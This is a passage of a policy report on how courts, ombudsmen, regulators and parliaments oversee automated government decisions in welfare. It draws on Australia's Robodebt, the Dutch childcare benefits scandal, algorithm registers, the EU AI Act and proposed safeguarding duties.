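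| Court | The evidence that the two sides produce | It can declare a practice unlawful and cancel decisions | Months to years. Amato's case took five months | The person affected, usually with a lawyer |
| Auditor | Accounts, files and computer systems | Nothing; it reports to parliament | Often close to a year | The auditor |
| Data protection authority | Personal data and the software that uses it | In the EU, it can stop the processing and impose fines | Often years. The Dutch findings came seven years after the risk model started | A complainant, or the authority |
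| Parliament | Ministers, officials and documents, though governments withhold some | New laws, and in many countries the government's removal | Weeks for a hearing, months or years for a law | A committee or a majority |

Ombudsmen and auditors can investigate almost anything without waiting for a complaint, but agencies don't have to do what they recommend. Tribunals and courts can overturn decisions, but only after someone brings a case, and that person may be ill or have no money. A data protection authority in the EU can open an investigation itself and order an agency to stop, but only over the use of personal data. The Dutch regulator could therefore condemn the use of nationality in the childcare benefits model, but it had little power over the rule that turned a €300 shortfall into a €10,000 debt.

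### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations to fill this gap. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. People would have a clear path to review, agencies would explain in plain language on their websites that they use automated decisions and how these work, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, unfairness, bias and difficulty of use.

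Both recommendations contain the words "should consider", so a government can accept them without passing a law. Recommendation 17.2 also doesn't mention a power to make an agency switch anything off.

The independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament in September 2026 that the government had accepted both recommendations and implemented neither, The Medical Republic reported. The Attorney-General's Department had consulted the public on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) lists 41 submissions and says only that officials are considering them. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the government asked the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

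Carney finds the consultation paper weak because it left out monitoring and enforcement. It also included a question about how to balance openness against protecting sensitive business processes, although the Commission had attached no such condition to Recommendation 17.1. Carney would require an agency to replace any supplier that refuses to disclose its algorithm, or to build the software itself, even if that costs more.

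Until a framework exists, agencies have to follow narrower rules. A federal policy updated in December 2025 requires them to assess the risks of AI and name an official responsible for each use. But *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that the policy covers only AI. It therefore doesn't apply to most automated decisions, which come from fixed rules, as Robodebt's did.

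Another safeguard applies when agencies ask for new laws. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by the office that drafts federal bills, tells agencies that software may make a decision under legislation only with express legal authority. The law must also make a named office-holder responsible for the result. These requirements are sensible, but they would not have applied to Robodebt because the department never asked Parliament to change the law. Parliament can also still authorise a great deal of automated decision-making, as the disability insurance bill showed.

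Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to put both recommendations into law. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole federal government, with disclosure of where agencies use automation, a person who can override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. An automated summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also mentions a public register and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. OPAX records no vote and no further stage since the day the bill was introduced. The bill looks unlikely to pass without government support, since four of the five other bills that OPAX lists under Chaney's name are no longer on Parliament's agenda.

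The AI safety regulator that the government announced in November 2026 will supervise companies that develop the most advanced AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists duties such as cybersecurity controls and incident reports. The regulator's name resembles the "AI Safety Commissioner" that the Commission suggested for the role in Recommendation 17.2, but none of these duties would lead it to examine a benefits agency's debt formula.

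### What Australia has changed

The Ombudsman's powers have grown the most. After officials misled the 2017 investigation, the Commission recommended that agency heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes the resulting bill, which became law in 2025. Investigators can log in to an agency's systems from their own office, and withholding reasonable help is an offence. An agency can refuse remote access if it would create an unacceptable security risk.

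With this access, an investigator could have found the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt without relying on officials to hand it over. But the investigators obtained that advice before they published, and the acting Ombudsman still left out the legal question. Carney notes that the office had strong powers in 2017 but did not use them, in a culture of "keeping in with government".

Funding may limit the Ombudsman more than the law does. The government promised A$2.3 million over four years to strengthen the Ombudsman's complaints team, and A$700,000 a year after that. If a specialist costs A$175,000 a year, the ongoing funding would pay for four people to oversee every federal agency.

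The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024. Its president can refer a fault that affects many people to the minister, the department or the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that the government revived the same year. The department then has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal can also publish its main rulings without naming the person, so agencies can no longer rely on their losses staying private. Under Robodebt, roughly 210 first-level rulings went against the scheme. The government appealed none of them, and they stayed secret.

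The tribunal had published only 104 social security rulings by the end of July 2025, although it had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June. Second-level hearings in these cases are no longer public, so outsiders depend on the rulings the tribunal chooses to release.

The first referral concerned wages that people had earned across two benefit fortnights. Services Australia's software had divided these wages unlawfully, which produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. A tribunal panel ruled on the issue in 2024, the department suspended recovery fairly quickly, and the president referred the issue to the council that December. The council declined to hold an inquiry in March 2025. Parliament eventually resolved the issue with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme. The tribunal handled the issue well, but no one was required to investigate the referral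 independently.

Carney reports that another fault, the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework, did not come to light through the tribunal. After recognising the problem, the department took ten months to pause the cancellations.

### Findings against individuals

In July 2023 the Royal Commission also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed section of its report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, reports its reasons: the Royal Commission had fully explored their conduct, and the anti-corruption commission could not impose sanctions.

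It later changed its mind and published its findings against two of the six on 11 March (NACC, 2026). The commission ruled out referring either of them for criminal charges (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026) and made no recommendations (SBS, *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

The findings matter because an official who is asked to mislead an ombudsman now knows that the lie may end up in a public report with their name on it. But one of these findings came nine years after the official misled the Ombudsman, and someone with a savings target to meet this year may not be deterred by the risk of being named nine years later. The commission also investigates corruption, so it would have had nothing to investigate if honest officials had run a badly designed scheme. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*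 argues that fixing the system will take much more.

### Public registers of algorithms

These institutions can investigate software only if they know it exists. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four agencies disclosed that they did so, and they did not explain clearly how. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

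From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this duty may cover ordinary software as well as AI, even if a person makes the final decision. The duty would have applied to Robodebt, but Carney points out that an agency need only reveal that it uses automation, not how the automation works. Details in Cabinet papers can still be withheld under freedom of information law, because the government rejected the Commission's call to end that exemption.

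Britain and the Netherlands have gone further and set up public registers. In Britain's, agencies use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff check it. The government made the form compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and covers ministries, councils and other public bodies, though no general law required them to use it.

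The British and Dutch registers were both far from complete at the last independent counts. The Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 British records in January 2025. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, of which about 5% were in the register. The Dutch figure is more useful because the auditors found out how many systems existed, while the share covered by the 33 British records is unknown. Both registers have grown since.

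The DWP used its letter scanner on claimants' post for about two years before it appeared in the register, and the entry omits the scanner's recall and precision. Even if the register lists every tool, a coroner or journalist may therefore be unable to learn from it whether a tool works.

A law with penalties might help, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed one in 2024. His bill would oblige British public bodies to keep a register and publish an assessment of each automated system, including a check for bias. Computer Weekly reports that it would also provide an independent service to settle disputes over automated decisions. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* shows that the bill had reached the Commons by September 2025 but was not law.

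Britain's looser rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator must now write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). That code could set out what a benefits agency has to publish about its software.

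### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A system that only does a narrow preparatory task, such as converting a scanned form to text, can be exempt unless it profiles people.

The developer of a high-risk system must look for risks throughout the system's life, test it, keep automatic logs and design it so that people can supervise it. The agency must assign that supervision to trained staff with the authority to intervene. These staff need to understand the system's limits, know that people tend to trust software too much, and be able to reject a result or stop the system. The agency must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

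Before first use, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. In a careful assessment of software that decides whether to stop a benefit, the public body would list people in hospital as an affected group and describe how it will find them and who will restore their payments. The public body sends the results to a national supervisor but does not need the supervisor's approval, so a careless assessment may go unchallenged until someone complains.

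These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July. The European Commission had argued, reasonably, that the technical standards developers need were not ready. But for 16 more months, an agency can launch a high-risk benefits system without the rights assessment. Data protection law still requires a separate assessment where the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Older systems may have longer, because the Act as first passed gave those already in use by public authorities until August 2030.

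A chatbot that only gives information is subject to much lighter duties. Since August 2026, the developer of a chatbot or voice assistant has had to ensure that people are clearly told they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. The chatbot becomes high-risk if the agency intends it to assess whether someone qualifies. Giving someone the rules for housing benefit is information, but telling them "You do not qualify" after ten questions about income comes very close to an assessment. An agency should treat it as one, because a person who gets that answer may never apply.

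The Act would have done little about the two scandals. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging. It could well have covered the Dutch risk model, and a rights assessment might have exposed the nationality indicator. But the all-or-nothing rule was an interpretation of benefits law that officials applied by hand.

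### A duty to safeguard claimants

In May 2025 the UK House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee recommended that the DWP have a statutory duty to safeguard vulnerable claimants, with the Secretary of State accountable for it. The duty would apply whatever technology the department uses.

The main argument for a statutory safeguarding duty is that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) now relies on its own guidance, which staff do not always follow and courts will not readily enforce. After Errol Graham starved to death, his family challenged the DWP's safeguarding policy in the High Court and lost in 2021. The court could consider only whether the policy was lawful, and no statute specifically required the department to protect people in his position. A statutory duty would give judges, ombudsmen and coroners a firmer standard for assessing the department's conduct. It might also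 give managers a reason to keep safeguarding staff when budgets are tight.

One argument against giving the DWP a safeguarding duty is that councils are better placed to help. Councils in England already have a duty to look into suspected abuse or neglect of adults with care needs, and they employ social workers, whereas the DWP mainly employs people who process claims. If both bodies had overlapping duties, each may leave a case to the other. DWP staff who fear being sued might also refer every sad caller to a council, making urgent cases harder to spot. It is also hard to decide who counts as vulnerable, and the DWP itself has wavered over whether to call its wording a definition or a description.

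The first of these objections is weaker than it looks, because if someone has no food after a benefit stops, only the DWP can restart it, not the council. Defining who is vulnerable is a real problem, but a narrower duty would avoid most of it. Parliament could require the DWP to speak to people before stopping their main income, or to take reasonable steps to find out whether stopping it would put them in serious danger. This fits Carri Swann's proposal to attach safeguards to types of decision, and staff would not have to work out first who is vulnerable.

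The government did not endorse the duty when the committee reported. The DWP replied that it was already consulting on a new safeguarding approach. A better approach would help, but a later minister could drop it without asking Parliament.

### Would the reforms catch a lawful scheme?

Robodebt ended because it was illegal. Carney therefore asks readers to imagine a future scheme that is legal but otherwise identical to Robodebt. Parliament could, for example, let an agency treat averaged income as a person's real income unless they prove otherwise within 28 days. The software would send the same letters, and people who had lost their payslips would owe the same money.

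Carney first asks whether people would find out what was happening. The law would reveal the averaging, but agencies need not publish their code, so the way the software matches employers' names or counts a wage twice could stay hidden. Carney considers the present guarantees of openness inadequate.

The person then has to get a review, and only about one in every 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the external tribunal. At 20,000 debts a week, that is about ten cases a week, spread among members who may never compare them. The old tribunal had no label for Robodebt cases, so staff later had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. Some harmful steps don't count as a "decision" that can be appealed. Australia has long used a secret statistical tool to sort unemployed people into different levels of help. They cannot challenge the result at the tribunal, although it affects whether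 they can meet the conditions for their payment. And if the law allows income averaging, a tribunal member can correct a miscalculated debt but cannot reject the method.

Carney's third question is whether one person's case would lead to action for everyone. The tribunal's president could now refer the problem, and the department would have to respond within three months, but it could reply that it was following the law. The last question is whether anyone would have to fix the scheme once it was exposed, and nobody would. Parliament could repeal the law, but the government that wanted the savings would usually have enough votes in the lower house to keep it.

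Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but do too little about faults built into a whole scheme. Australia's aged care assessment tool has since provided something close to a real-world test. The dispute over the tool is mainly about whether its results are right, not whether it is legal.

iTnews reported that the Ombudsman's office confirmed in April 2026, five months after the tool became compulsory, that it was investigating complaints. The office found against the department that October. This is better than Robodebt, which ran for over four years. An ombudsman can criticise a scheme as unreasonable even if it is lawful, and this one did so in public. But older people will have waited 14 months for a limited remedy, the review route due in January 2027. This supports Carney's pessimism about remedies, although the Ombudsman did more than the office's record under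 Robodebt suggested it would.

In countries with enforceable human rights, courts can also stop a scheme that parliament has authorised. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the Dutch law behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Australia has no national bill of rights that would let a judge do the same. Such rights help only if someone argues them and judges are willing to consider them. Even in the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment of childcare benefit until 2019.

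### Regulating by risk or by harm

Both the EU's Act and Chaney's proposals put the strictest controls on the riskiest uses. Software that refunds part of a doctor's bill under a fixed formula needs less supervision than software that cancels someone's income. Chaney wants to keep the burden on agencies small so that they can still save time. If every calculation needed a full assessment, the few people qualified to do the work would spend most of their time on harmless systems.

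Carney argues that in welfare these risk tiers have "no appeal at all". The main example is Services Australia's incorrect division of wages. Each error was small, so an official grading the system would probably have called it low-risk. But if an error took A$8 a fortnight, one person would lose A$1,040 over five years, and 100,000 people would lose A$104 million. Officials on good salaries may also misjudge what a small debt means to someone with no savings, or how badly an accusation of cheating hurts. Carney prefers a framework based on harm, with impact assessments, individual remedies and full disclosure for every automated welfare system. It would count lost time and lost control over one's affairs as well as lost money. Carney thinks Watson and colleagues' list of harms fits welfare best.

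Much of this disagreement is about how to measure risk. If an agency multiplies the size of an error by the number of people it could affect and the years it could last, the A$8 mistake no longer looks trivial. A risk-based law could also put every benefits decision in its top tier. The EU's Act comes close to this, and Chaney's policy paper gives cancelling a benefit as an example of high risk.

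Carney's objection is stronger on who decides. An agency that grades its own software has a reason to grade it low, especially if a higher grade would delay the savings. And a law that grades AI but not fixed rules leaves some of the most harmful software ungraded. For benefits, it would be safer to apply the full protections to any software that can reduce or reclaim someone's money, and let an outside body grant exemptions.

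### Prevention or review afterwards

Carney's preference for acting early conflicts with how governments make budgets. Ministers keep large savings measures secret until they announce them, so outsiders can't help design them. By then the savings are already in the budget, and consultation tends to become a request to approve what ministers have decided. Carney thinks a public hearing before an independent body, like those for planning applications, would probably be an adequate safeguard, but governments have never seriously considered it because of the cost, the delay and the politics.

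As a fallback, Carney suggests launching such a scheme only as a trial, which the agency can change in response to what users report. The finance ministry would have to accept that the savings may shrink. This would be an improvement, but the department went ahead with Robodebt despite the results of two pilots.

A trial therefore protects people only if somebody other than the agency decides whether the full launch goes ahead. The body in Recommendation 17.2 could make that decision if Parliament gave it the power to refuse a launch. The agency would publish the trial's results, including how many people failed to reply and how often an independent recalculation changed the answer. The outside body would then have, say, 60 days to approve the full launch, order changes or stop it. Robodebt was planned to cover 866,857 discrepancies, so a 60-day delay would have been worthwhile if it meant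 finding the fault in a pilot of 2,600 people.

The system would still need review after launch. A trial in spring won't show what happens to seasonal workers in winter, a law can change while the software stays the same, and some harm appears only after years of small deductions. The outside body should therefore keep the power to stop the system once it is running, without waiting for a claimant to complain. Ministers will object that an unelected regulator could block a policy voters chose. Parliament could answer this by keeping the right to overrule the regulator in a public vote after seeing the trial results.
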